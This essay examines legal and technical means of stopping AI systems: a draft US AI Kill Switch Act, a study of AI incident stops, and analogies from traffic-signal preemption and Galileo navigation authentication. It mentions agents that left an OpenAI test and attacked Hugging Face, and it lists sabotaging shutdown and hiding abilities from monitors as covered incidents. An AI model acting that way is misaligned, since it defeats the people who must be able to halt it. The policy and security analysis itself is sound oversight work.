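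The U.S. Congress draft of 13 July would require a covered company to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order any of these or another proportionate measure. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred.

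A model would be covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company would be covered if it operates such a model, offers it to others through an online service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary could revise both definitions by rule. Under these definitions, the power would apply to model providers rather than agent operators. If a delivery company's dispatch agent went wrong, the Secretary could order the model's provider to cut off the company's account but could not order the delivery company to do anything. A firm that ran a powerful model only for itself would not be covered either.

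Any one of the following would count as a covered incident, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
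- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last item is very broad. Almost any agent that misreads its task could be described as pursuing an unintended goal, and the draft does not require harm. The exception for testing could also lead to disputes. The attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that it happened during structured testing. The government could have replied that the agents had left the test environment by then.

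However, the June directive, the one emergency stop that Washington actually ordered, would probably not have met the bill's conditions. The government complained that a person could get around the safeguards, but nobody had shown any deaths or damage on that scale, or a model escaping control. The bill also has no clause removing the export-control route.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell affected users where possible, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The Secretary would then have to verify compliance by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic review. This verification requirement is a strength of the draft, given how long OpenAI took to find the last running version of its own experimental models. The Secretary would also have to report the incident and the order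 to Congress.

A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, though the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Fines could reach $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for violating other parts of the law. A technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of finding it would not count as a violation, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might escape a fine if it repaired the switch in time.

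The draft has other weak points. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, so the Secretary might not know to use the emergency power for two weeks. The order has no expiry date, and the draft sets no conditions for switching the system back on. Aviation regulators handle the return to service better. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it also set no end date, but it later specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again.

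The missing method for checking that an order is genuine would not be hard to add. The Secretary would have to make yearly rules on shutdown capability and publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and could use either to specify signed orders or a fixed contact point. Until then, a company that received an order would have to work out for itself whether the Secretary had sent it, while facing a possible fine of $20 million a day for not complying. An impostor could exploit this, since a company might obey a fake order rather than risk a fine by delaying to check.

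Perez describes the introduced version as having the same four powers and review timetable as the draft. The U.S. Congress bill was still in committee in late October, with no recorded votes. It had twelve cosponsors by then, ten Democrats and two Republicans.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The AI Kill Switch Act would be the first American law to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Perez examined forty laws, standards, international texts and company policies and found only seven that contain a binding stop requirement of any kind: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation, while the other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. None of the forty covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the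 power supply.

The figure of seven in forty slightly understates the legal power to stop AI systems. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and counting them as one would change the figure to seven in 28. Several others are company policies or technical standards with no legal force. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials withdraw a machine from service. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that few laws written for AI cover stopping a system than that officials lack the power to stop one.

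In his second study, Perez examined what happens in practice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. He then removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The finding that about 80% of incidents involved no stop is based on the remaining 1,213. For each incident, the models recorded what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Withdrawing a product after the harm was over did not count as a stop.

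People and institutions caused most of the 241 stops that did occur. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies or executives ordered a stop in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Built-in technical cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was possible but the means or the authority did not exist. Perez judged that authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. For agents, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 incidents, which fits the earlier figures on missing technical means. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, too few to support firm conclusions about today's software agents.

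The coding itself has limits. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, which sounds high, but "no stop" is so common that they would often have agreed by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for this question, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Since the models agreed 80% of the time, this implies that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. On whether a stop had been feasible, they agreed in 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 cases on which both models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five.

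The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less reliable, because there is no figure for how often the models agreed on it. Perez also applied a rule that counted the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Many of those cases would count as technical gaps if the lack of reliable detection tools were blamed instead. The 80% figure is more reliable, and deciding the disputed cases the other way would raise it to about 86%. But it covers only reported incidents, and a database of harms tends to miss systems that were stopped before they hurt anyone, because those cases rarely make the news. The figure therefore probably overstates how rarely people stop misbehaving AI in general.

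### What victims and courts can do

People harmed by an AI system have almost no power to order it stopped. Under the EU AI Act, they may complain to a market-surveillance authority, which is only required to take the complaint into account. The strongest right is in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which lets a person shown in an intimate image published without consent demand its removal. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, without a court order. The Act doesn't halt the system that made the image, but it shows that a legislature can give victims a direct right to demand action if the harm is easy to recognize and the remedy is narrow.

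Other victims have to go to court, so they must know whom to sue and be able to afford it. Of the 41 court-ordered stops that Perez counted, only 13 rested on private claims, such as breach of contract or injury. The other 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights. In one of these, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

Courts can also cancel an official's stop order, but that may not undo the damage the order caused. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-well disaster, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the judge's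 injunction covered only the first order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company that won its case under the Kill Switch Act might similarly find that its customers had already left.

### Who should decide

The bill's sponsors, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want the federal government to have the final decision. Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Supporters quoted by his office add that no current law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their own systems, and that Congress should settle the matter before a crisis occurs. One supporter also argues that companies that can stop their agents will be able to sell them for more demanding work.

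At least some of the companies are open to a government role. Anthropic's complaint in June concerned the lack of a fair procedure and technical evidence, and a law with published grounds and court review would address part of it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. But these proposals concern the pace of development and would not settle who can halt a system already in service.

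The best argument for letting companies decide when to stop their AI systems is that they know those systems far better than any agency does. Companies do sometimes halt their own work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model wherever stronger security controls were missing, because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic had undone some training of an earlier model in February and frozen some of its training environments in April, but it did not tell the public about either until August, so outsiders could not have relied on these measures before then. Developers also profit from keeping their systems running, and Perez found no commitment in the main company safety policies to being able to interrupt a model already in use.

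The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims in its headline that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, and the article traces the bill to science-fiction scenarios. "Doomsday" seems an exaggeration, since the bill lets a Secretary choose throttling over shutdown and requires the rule-makers to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. But the worry is partly justified, because once hospitals or power companies depend on a model, anyone who can halt it, lawfully or by forging an order, can also halt their operations.

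*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names an issuer and lists the measures available, so it is clearer than the June directive on the first two points. It is least clear on when a stop is justified, because its definition of lost control could cover a trivial mistake as well as a catastrophe. Colgan and colleagues object instead that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how the decision would be carried out.

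Perez would spread the responsibility more widely. Each company that controls a point where the system can be stopped would have to maintain a way to stop it there, and the agency overseeing the system could order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt a specific activity that threatened serious and imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and name who may certify that it is safe to resume. This proposal answers several complaints about the June directive and the Kill Switch Act, but more companies would take orders from officials they may never have met. Perez accepts that this gives impostors more opportunities, and he would require each recipient to verify, by means the agent cannot influence, that a command is authentic and authorized.

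## What happened when traffic lights trusted anyone who asked for priority?

Signal preemption lets the crew of a fire engine, ambulance or police car change traffic lights in their favour. It closely resembles an external stop command because the crew is giving an urgent order to a machine that another organization, usually the city, owns and runs. No city employee approves the order before the lights change, so a box on the street corner has to accept or reject it by itself. The order is also partly an order to stop, since drivers on the crossing road get a red light.

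When a junction's controller receives a priority request, it leaves its normal sequence and gives the approaching vehicle the right of way. Iteris' *PS03*, an entry in a catalogue of traffic services, describes more advanced versions that also clear the queue ahead of the vehicle and hold back conflicting traffic. Afterwards, the controller has to return to its normal sequence. A separate safety device monitors the controller. If two conflicting directions are about to get a green light together, the device overrides the controller and puts the junction into a safe state until somebody resets it. A forged request can therefore change which traffic has the right of way, but it should not be able to give conflicting directions a green light at the same time.

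### Why the receivers checked so little

Most American preemption equipment uses infrared light, according to a news story that Schneier (2023) shared on his security blog in *A Device to Turn Traffic Lights Green*. A lamp on the vehicle flashes in a particular pattern, and when a receiver on the traffic-light pole recognizes it, the lights change. In the basic version, the receiver cannot identify whose lamp is flashing.

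Several of Schneier's readers suggested reasons for this design. One argued that a simple one-way signal, repeated to a receiver a short distance away, is very robust, and that a fire crew from a neighbouring town can use it without any preparation. A selfish driver who cheats disturbs only one cycle at one junction, and pedestrians can already hold up traffic by pressing a button. If cheating became common, the reader added, prosecuting the cheats might be easier than building a more secure system. Another reader thought the designers had relied on secrecy and on the assumption that few people could build a transmitter and fewer would want to.

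These are outsiders' guesses, but they fit the consequences of the two errors. Missing a real request delays an ambulance, while accepting a false one makes some drivers wait. Accepting every request was defensible when transmitters were expensive and hard to copy, but much less so once cheap programmable gadgets could produce the same signal. In the story Schneier passed on, a hacker had reprogrammed one of these gadgets to imitate an emergency vehicle's lamp.

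### The federal law on transmitters

Imitating a preemption signal was already a federal crime by then. Congress had added section 39 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code in August 2005. Anyone who knowingly sells a preemption transmitter to a "nonqualifying user" faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. A nonqualifying user who uses one without authorization faces up to six months in prison, a fine, or both. Qualifying users are people acting for a public agency, or for a private company authorized by law to provide services such as firefighting, policing, ambulances, public transport or maintenance for a government. Classroom use is exempt.

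The definition of a transmitter, "any mechanism that can change or alter a traffic signal's phase time or sequence", is so broad that it would cover a reprogrammed gadget as well as a lamp made for fire engines. Punishing sellers more heavily than users makes sense if the aim is to keep transmitters scarce, because one seller can supply many drivers. But that works poorly when buyers can turn a general-purpose device into a transmitter with software.

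Section 39 does not require cities to install receivers that check who is asking. Its effect depends on catching people, and one of Schneier's readers pointed out that a narrow infrared beam is hard to detect. Another reader had lived in two cities where a white lamp beside the traffic light came on during preemption. The lamp showed the crew that their request had worked, and it could also alert a police officer to possible misuse if it was lit with no emergency vehicle or bus in sight.

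### Why a vehicle number is not enough

Some cities have newer equipment that sends a vehicle code with each request and logs successful and failed attempts. A city can then reject codes that are not on its list, and compare the log with the recorded positions of its own vehicles to find requests that none of them made.

A number sent in the clear still does not authenticate the sender. Like a car's number plate, it identifies a vehicle but can be copied. Anyone who intercepts a genuine request also gets the number, and the receiver cannot distinguish a copy from the original. If someone sent a copy, the log would show an innocent crew's number, and blocking that number would take priority away from a real ambulance.

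A request can authenticate the vehicle only if it contains something that an eavesdropper cannot reuse, such as a digital signature or message authentication code that covers both the request and the current time. One manufacturer's patent, which a reader of Schneier's blog found, describes a related approach in which the vehicle's identification is encrypted with a key that changes over time, so a recording should soon stop working. Another patent from the same company uses the vehicle's identification itself as the security code. If the company's system sends that code unencrypted, anyone who records the signal can learn it.

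### The invented cyclists

In 2020 two Dutch security researchers, Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, showed that moving requests onto the internet could make the problem worse. Dutch cities had begun connecting traffic lights to smartphone apps so that lights could turn green sooner for approaching cyclists. Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future*, the researchers' own account, describes two such systems. Neither could distinguish one cyclist from another, and the second required no authentication at all. The researchers could use a computer anywhere to make the lights respond to nonexistent cyclists.

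The invented cyclists got a green light sooner, or at once if the junction was empty, and everyone else got a red. The junction's own safety system still prevented conflicting greens. Zolder called the result "annoying" but noted that annoyed drivers can become dangerous. An infrared lamp reaches only the junction in front of it, but this weakness let one person disturb lights in about ten municipalities from home.

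DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* reported that the flaw might affect more than a hundred traffic lights, and that the authorities planned to connect about 1,200 junctions. Talking Traffic, the partnership of local authorities and app makers behind the scheme, replied that the apps could not have given green lights to traffic from more than one direction. The apps went offline for improvement. Neelen had no indication that anyone could pose as another kind of road user, but said posing as an ambulance would be more serious.

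According to Zolder, the European standard for these messages supports digital signatures, but the systems that the researchers examined either left them out or used them incorrectly. Signatures would have shown which phone had reported a hundred journeys in an hour, but a registered phone could still have signed a false position. The researchers conceded that a system like this has to trust some of what road users report.

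### The Dutch radio system

Four years later, Alwin Peppels, another Dutch security researcher, examined KAR, the older short-range radio system that emergency vehicles and buses were using. The Netherlands has had KAR since 2005. Peppels built a device that imitated an emergency vehicle's transmitter and turned a red light green, DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* reported. heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030* adds that the method worked over long distances and could affect several junctions at once. Peppels presented the work at a conference in The Hague in October 2024. Newer lights that do not use KAR were unaffected.

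According to the reports, the vulnerable equipment would be gone by 2030. Van Lierop writes in *IT en OT living apart together* that the Netherlands had been phasing the system out since 2016, so Peppels' demonstration came eight years into a fourteen-year replacement. The work is slow because, according to Computable, every piece of hardware has to change. The vulnerable receivers often sit in separate boxes, so workers need not take down the lights, but they still have to visit each junction.

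"Tens of thousands of traffic lights" probably counts individual signals, and a junction has many. *Uitwerking gezamenlijke voorzieningen Talking Traffic voor hulpdiensten*, a planning document from around 2021 by the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, counts about 5,500 signal installations in the Netherlands. By then, the first 800 had been converted to "intelligent" installations that can receive requests over the internet, and there was money to convert another 1,000 to 2,000. That would still have left at least 2,700 unconverted.

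The vehicles have moved faster. In January 2026 the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Mobiliteitsbeleid*, a letter to the Dutch parliament, announced that the fire service had joined the ambulances on the new system, with more than 2,300 fire vehicles in 20 of the country's 25 safety regions. According to Security Management's *Slimme verkeerslichten helpen de brandweer sneller en veiliger op weg*, a cloud platform sends each vehicle's position to the lights along its route. Some lights can't use this yet, and road authorities will convert them over the coming years. The project's leader also expects later links to bollards, barriers, gates and bridges, where a false request could do more harm than delaying traffic.

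Computable describes the new Talking Traffic systems as resistant to the latest methods of intrusion. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 findings, which concerned apps from the same programme. The replacement removes the weakness Peppels found, but it also puts an internet service between the vehicle and the junction, so security now depends on how well that service checks its users. Its owners can, however, repair a central service without sending anyone to 5,500 junctions.

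### Writing the permission into the certificate

American and European engineers have developed a more thorough solution for connected vehicles, which exchange radio messages with one another and with roadside equipment. Each sender signs its messages and holds a certificate, based on the IEEE 1609.2 standard, that also states what the sender may do.

Schneeberger, Anderson and O'Hara (2019), in *Provider Service Identifiers (PSID) and Service Specific Permissions (SSP) Technical Primer*, written for the US Department of Transportation, explain the two fields involved. The first lists the services for which the holder may sign messages, such as collision warnings or requests to traffic lights. The second is optional and grants particular privileges within a service. For example, a fire engine can hold permission for emergency preemption while a bus holds permission only for the lower priority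 given to public transport. The junction can then refuse a bus that asks for emergency preemption.

The US Security Credential Management System (SCMS) is the public key infrastructure behind these certificates. Suppose a fire department buys a new engine, and one night the crew drives to a fire in the next town. The request would go through roughly these steps:

1. Before the engine enters service, the department enrols its radio unit with the SCMS for specific services and privileges. Somebody has to confirm at this point that the unit really belongs to a fire engine, because no later step repeats that check.
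2. The SCMS issues certificates containing those permissions. The matching private keys stay in the vehicle.
3. As the engine nears a junction, its unit signs a request. ISO (2019) lists the kind of information such a request contains, including the junction, the lanes by which the vehicle will enter and leave, its class and the time at which it needs the green light.
4. The roadside unit checks the signature, then checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and is still valid, and that the message is recent.
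5. It compares the request with the permissions in the certificate. An ordinary car's request fails here even if its signature is flawless.
6. The controller decides how to fit the request in, perhaps after another emergency vehicle's, and the junction sends back a status message.

The certificate works even though the engine has never used this junction before and the town keeps no list of its neighbour's vehicles. Like the infrared lamp, it works for a crew from anywhere, but it shuts out anyone without permission. It cannot prove that there is a fire, so a crew that used its siren without an emergency would still pass all six steps. Cities therefore still need to keep logs and discipline crews for misuse.

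Speed is no longer a strong reason to leave out the signature. Moerman (2021) reported in *Link quality does not matter if you're too late*, a presentation on Dutch tests, that security added some tens of milliseconds to a direct radio message, against a typical limit of 100 milliseconds. Those messages carried signal timings from the lights to vehicles, but a request from a vehicle to the lights should need similar work.

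### What the pilots ran into

New York City, Tampa and Wyoming were the first places to try these permissions with a production version of the SCMS. They found no official guidance on what the privilege field should contain for many of their applications, including requests to traffic lights, so they wrote their own with their suppliers and the department. Without a shared meaning for the field, a certificate from one place might be useless in another.

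Schneeberger and colleagues warn that if a device enrols with the wrong permissions, workers may have to take roadside units down from their poles or bring vehicles back to the depot to correct the mistake. A city therefore has to decide what each device may ask for before it installs anything.

The pilot teams also met resistance to their plan to include privileges in the certificates for the basic message in which every vehicle broadcasts its position and speed. Others in the field were uneasy about defining at enrolment what a vehicle may do, and the teams dropped the idea for that message. They kept it for messages sent by the junctions, because some of these carried speed limits that a forger might want to change.

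The messages that describe a junction's layout were signed at the roadside in Tampa and at the traffic management centre in New York. The specification for roadside units did not support New York's method, so the city and its supplier devised a temporary workaround. The advantage of central signing is that a thief who breaks open a street cabinet will not find the key.

Newer guidance has partly addressed this gap. In November 2025, six years after the pilots had reported it, SAE International's *Minimum Requirements to Support Traffic Signal Priority and Preemption* (2025) set out a nationally interoperable way for connected vehicles to request priority. The standard has no effect at a junction until somebody buys equipment that follows it.

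The European Union has a certificate policy for connected transport that allows several certificate authorities to appear on one common trust list. Traficom's *C-ITS pilot final report* (2024), from the Finnish transport agency, expects that operators of roadside and vehicle units will have to move to a stricter security level, which includes meeting an international standard for managing information security. The Finnish pilot also found that direct radio and longer-range messages were about equally fast, but the longer-range messages were unsigned, so the comparison favored them. Finland has been preparing a nationwide priority service based on emergency vehicles' locations, scheduled for summer 2026 according to Fintraffic's *Emergency vehicles to get priority to green lights throughout Finland*.

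### Permissions and old receivers in a stop channel

A stopping authority's certificate could use the same two kinds of field. The transport regulator's certificate in the earlier example could permit it to pause dispatch agents but not shut them down. The executor could then reject an order outside those limits without calling anyone, even if it had never heard from that regulator before. The pilots' experience suggests agreeing on what "pause" and "dispatch agent" mean would take longer than implementing the cryptography.

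The junctions' separate safety device is also worth copying, because it limits the harm from any request, even a forged one that passes every check. An agent that controls machinery could respond to every stop command by moving to a safe state, so that a false stop causes a delay rather than deaths.

Receivers already in service are the harder problem. Van Lierop notes that industrial equipment often has to last 30 to 50 years, and ITS UK's *‘Stuck on Red’ campaign launched to tackle decline in traffic tech* reported 15,000 obsolete signal controllers in England in January 2026, though the campaign speaks for an industry that would gain from replacing them. An agent running in a data centre is much easier to update than roadside equipment, but a delivery robot may not be, especially if its manufacturer has gone out of business. Cities own their junctions, whereas a regulator would have to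 get every operator to install the new check. Until they all had, the regulator would have to either keep accepting unsigned commands, which a forger can also send, or cut off receivers that can't process anything else. Dutch road authorities face the same choice with their old radios.

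## How did satellite navigation authenticate a one-way broadcast?

Satellite navigation had far more old receivers than the Dutch traffic lights did, and nobody could recall them. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) puts the users of Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, at more than four billion. In July 2025, Galileo began an authentication service on its free public signal, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Older receivers kept working because they ignore the extra data. OSNMA is a useful model for a stop channel because one authority has to prove that its messages are authentic to a huge number of machines that it knows nothing about and that cannot reply.

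### Why receivers believed false signals

In global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as Galileo and the American GPS, each satellite broadcasts the time and data about its orbit. A receiver measures when the signals arrive, works out its distance from each satellite and calculates its position. It needs signals from at least four satellites because it has to calculate the error in its own clock as well as its position in three dimensions.

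Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Aircraft systems generally detect this jamming, but spoofing is harder to detect because the false signals look genuine. The design of the civilian signals is public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, and for decades nothing in the signals proved who had sent them. A receiver also couldn't request proof of identity from the sender, as a web browser can from a website, because it only receives signals.

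Two researchers, Warner and Johnston, published a demonstration of GPS spoofing in 2003, 22 years before OSNMA entered service. Governments had encrypted signals for their own use, but this encryption depends on keeping the keys secret, which is impossible if every phone has one.

CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide for air traffic control organizations, opens with a case from April 2024. The crew of an aircraft cleared to land in good weather received a warning that they were too close to the ground. They broke off the landing and climbed to 6,500 feet without permission, although the published procedure called for 2,000. Fortunately, no other aircraft was above them. CANSO attributes the warning to GNSS interference. The warning had much the same effect as a false stop. Such warnings can also lead to missed stops, because pilots who have seen many false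 alarms may ignore a real one.

### How many flights it affects

Estimates of satellite navigation interference differ widely because they count different things. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) collects incident reports in a shared database, which recorded 67% more jamming incidents and 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). Some of that rise could come from crews getting better at recognizing and reporting interference.

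CANSO quotes a much steeper increase, from about 300 incidents a day worldwide in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day that August. The figures come from OPSGROUP, a network of flight operations workers, and count both jamming and spoofing. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* gives a workgroup's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month, or roughly 1,300 a day. It also reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or fewer than 60 a day. These counts differ so widely that the upward trend is much more certain than any daily total.

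The increase has not produced an obvious rise in accidents. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, compared with 54 accidents the year before. But accidents are so rare that a small added risk could easily go unnoticed in these totals.

Lo, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, looked for spoofing directly in the GPS positions that most airliners continually broadcast. If an airliner's reported position suddenly jumps farther than the aircraft could have flown, its receiver has probably accepted false signals. Their paper, *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, reports persistent spoofing in Russia, in Myanmar and along the border between India and Pakistan, and further cases from the eastern Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf. Near Smolensk in Russia, passing airliners appeared to be circling the city.

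The airliners were probably not the intended targets. The false tracks in Russia were kilometres across and moved at speeds that suit large drones or cruise missiles. Those in Myanmar were mostly under 200 metres across, which suggests the targets were small commercial drones. The spoofing in Myanmar continued after the March 2025 earthquake, even though international rescue teams needed satellite navigation.

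This method detects only GPS spoofing, and only where airliners fly and volunteers on the ground pick up their broadcasts. Detections on the India-Pakistan border stopped for a time in April and May 2025, during fighting between the two countries. Lo and colleagues think airlines were avoiding the area and the spoofing continued. Their study therefore shows where spoofing happens but gives no worldwide total.

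### TESLA with a chain of four keys

Giving every receiver the same secret key to check a message authentication code (MAC) would have been as risky for Galileo as for the regulator with its delivery robots. A digital signature avoids this risk but takes more space. A Galileo satellite has room for 600 bits of authentication data every 30 seconds, according to *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026). A signature of the kind Galileo uses would fill 512 of those bits, whereas a shortened MAC needs only 40. A guess at a 40-bit MAC has about one chance in a trillion of being right.

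TESLA (Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication) makes MACs safe to use in a broadcast by giving receivers each key only after it has become useless for forgery. Engineers have proposed the same method for aircraft position broadcasts, whose messages are similarly short of space.

The method depends on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Here is how it would work with a chain of four keys:

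1. The operator picks a random secret key, K4. It applies the one-way function F to get K3, applies F again to get K2, and then again to get K1. One more application gives K0, the root key, which the operator never uses to protect data.
2. The operator signs K0 with its private key and broadcasts both K0 and the signature. Receivers check the signature with the operator's public key and store K0.
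3. In the first period, the operator broadcasts navigation data with a MAC made from K1. Nobody else knows K1 yet, so receivers can only store the data and the MAC.
4. In the second period, the operator reveals K1 and sends new data with a MAC made from K2. Each receiver applies F to K1. If the result is K0, the key is genuine, and the receiver uses it to check the MAC from the first period.
5. The operator continues in the same way until it has revealed K4. By then it needs a new chain with a newly signed root.

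In an example with small numbers, F squares a number, divides the result by 8,633 and keeps the remainder. If K4 is 5,000, then K3 is 7,465, K2 is 210, K1 is 935 and K0 is 2,292. When the operator reveals 935, a receiver squares it to get 874,225, divides by 8,633 and finds a remainder of 2,292. That matches the signed root, so 935 belongs to the chain.

The operator creates the keys and then reveals them in reverse order. Anyone who knows K2 can calculate K1, but K1 doesn't help anyone find K2. If the operator revealed the keys in the order it made them, anyone could calculate all the rest from the first one. A computer could reverse the toy function at once by trying every number up to 8,633, but Galileo uses a standard cryptographic function, SHA-256, and 128-bit keys, which have about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values.

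A lost message does little harm. A receiver that misses K1 and K2 can apply F three times to K3 and should still get K0. It can then compute the missing keys from K3 and check any data it stored earlier.

### Why the clock matters and the answer comes late

Once the operator has revealed K1, anyone can use it to make a valid MAC for false data. A receiver must therefore reject any message protected by K1 that arrives after the key's release, so it needs a reasonably accurate clock. If its clock is too far behind, it may accept a forgery sent after the release.

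The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* requires the receiver's clock to be accurate only to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the operating mode. Receivers with poorer clocks can use a second set of MACs whose keys Galileo releases five minutes later than usual. The extra delay allows a larger clock error but slows verification. A receiver cannot safely set its clock from the broadcast it is trying to authenticate, so it needs another source of time, at least when it starts up.

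CANSO describes how spoofing can change an aircraft's clock as well as its apparent position. The ground system may then detect the wrong time on the aircraft's text messages and end the connection. An executor that set its clock from unauthenticated satellite signals might similarly reject genuine stop commands.

TESLA always delays verification, because a receiver that could check a message immediately would already hold the key needed to forge it. The delay may be too long for a stop command, but satellite navigation can tolerate it because orbit data stay valid for some time. A receiver can keep navigating with the last set it authenticated while it waits to check the next.

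### Five layers of trust

Each item that a receiver checks depends on another item above it. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Signal-in-Space Interface Control Document* (2022) describes most of the chain:

| Item | What proves it genuine | How receivers get it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC on the navigation data | A TESLA key | By satellite | Continually |
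| TESLA key | The root key of the chain | By satellite | Every 30 seconds |
| Root key | A digital signature | By satellite | At least once a day |
| Public key that checks the signature | The Merkle tree | By satellite or online | After up to several years |
| Top of the Merkle tree | A certificate | Online only | Typically after more than ten years |

All participating satellites reveal the same TESLA key at the same time, with a new key every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A receiver that had only the original root of a long chain might have to apply the one-way function many thousands of times to check the latest key. Galileo avoids this by signing a more recent key from the chain as a new root at least once a day.

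Only some satellites transmit the authentication data. When the specification appeared in 2022, 20 did at any one time, and they also sent MACs for the other satellites' data. The group of 20 kept changing, and receivers could not predict which satellites would be in it.

The Merkle tree lets Galileo introduce new public keys without requiring every receiver to reconnect to the internet. At the bottom of the tree are 16 places, called leaves, for future public keys and an alert message. Galileo computes a hash, a short fingerprint made with a one-way function, for each leaf. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one value remains. This value, at the top of the tree, is called the root.

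Suppose a receiver stores only that top value, and a satellite sends it the sixth public key along with four other hashes, one for each level of the tree. The receiver hashes the key, combines the result with the first of the four hashes, combines that result with the second, and continues through the fourth. If the final result matches the stored value, the key was in the original tree. A forger would need a different key that led to the same top value, and the one-way function makes finding one practically impossible.

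The top value has to come from the European GNSS Service Centre's website. Installing it is a one-off task that requires a connection to the Centre and to the EU Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA), which runs Galileo's services. EUSPA's public key infrastructure produces the certificates, and the Service Centre publishes them. The root authority, which covers the whole European space programme, vouches for Galileo's authority, which vouches for one that deals only with OSNMA. In January 2024 the Service Centre announced a certificate for the tree and published steps for manufacturers to check the top value.

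The receiver holds no secrets, but the manufacturer must prevent anyone from replacing the stored top value, because a receiver with a false one would accept a forger's keys. This is much easier for a regulator than keeping a secret in every robot, though it still depends on whoever makes and controls the device.

### Planned renewals and emergency withdrawals

Galileo has separate procedures for replacing expiring keys and keys that can no longer be trusted. Receivers can keep authenticating while expiring keys are replaced. In a planned change of public key, the satellites first broadcast the new key for up to a day while the old one is still in use. They then start using a root signed with the new key and continue to announce the change for up to another day. Before a TESLA chain runs out, they broadcast the next chain's signed root for 24 hours.

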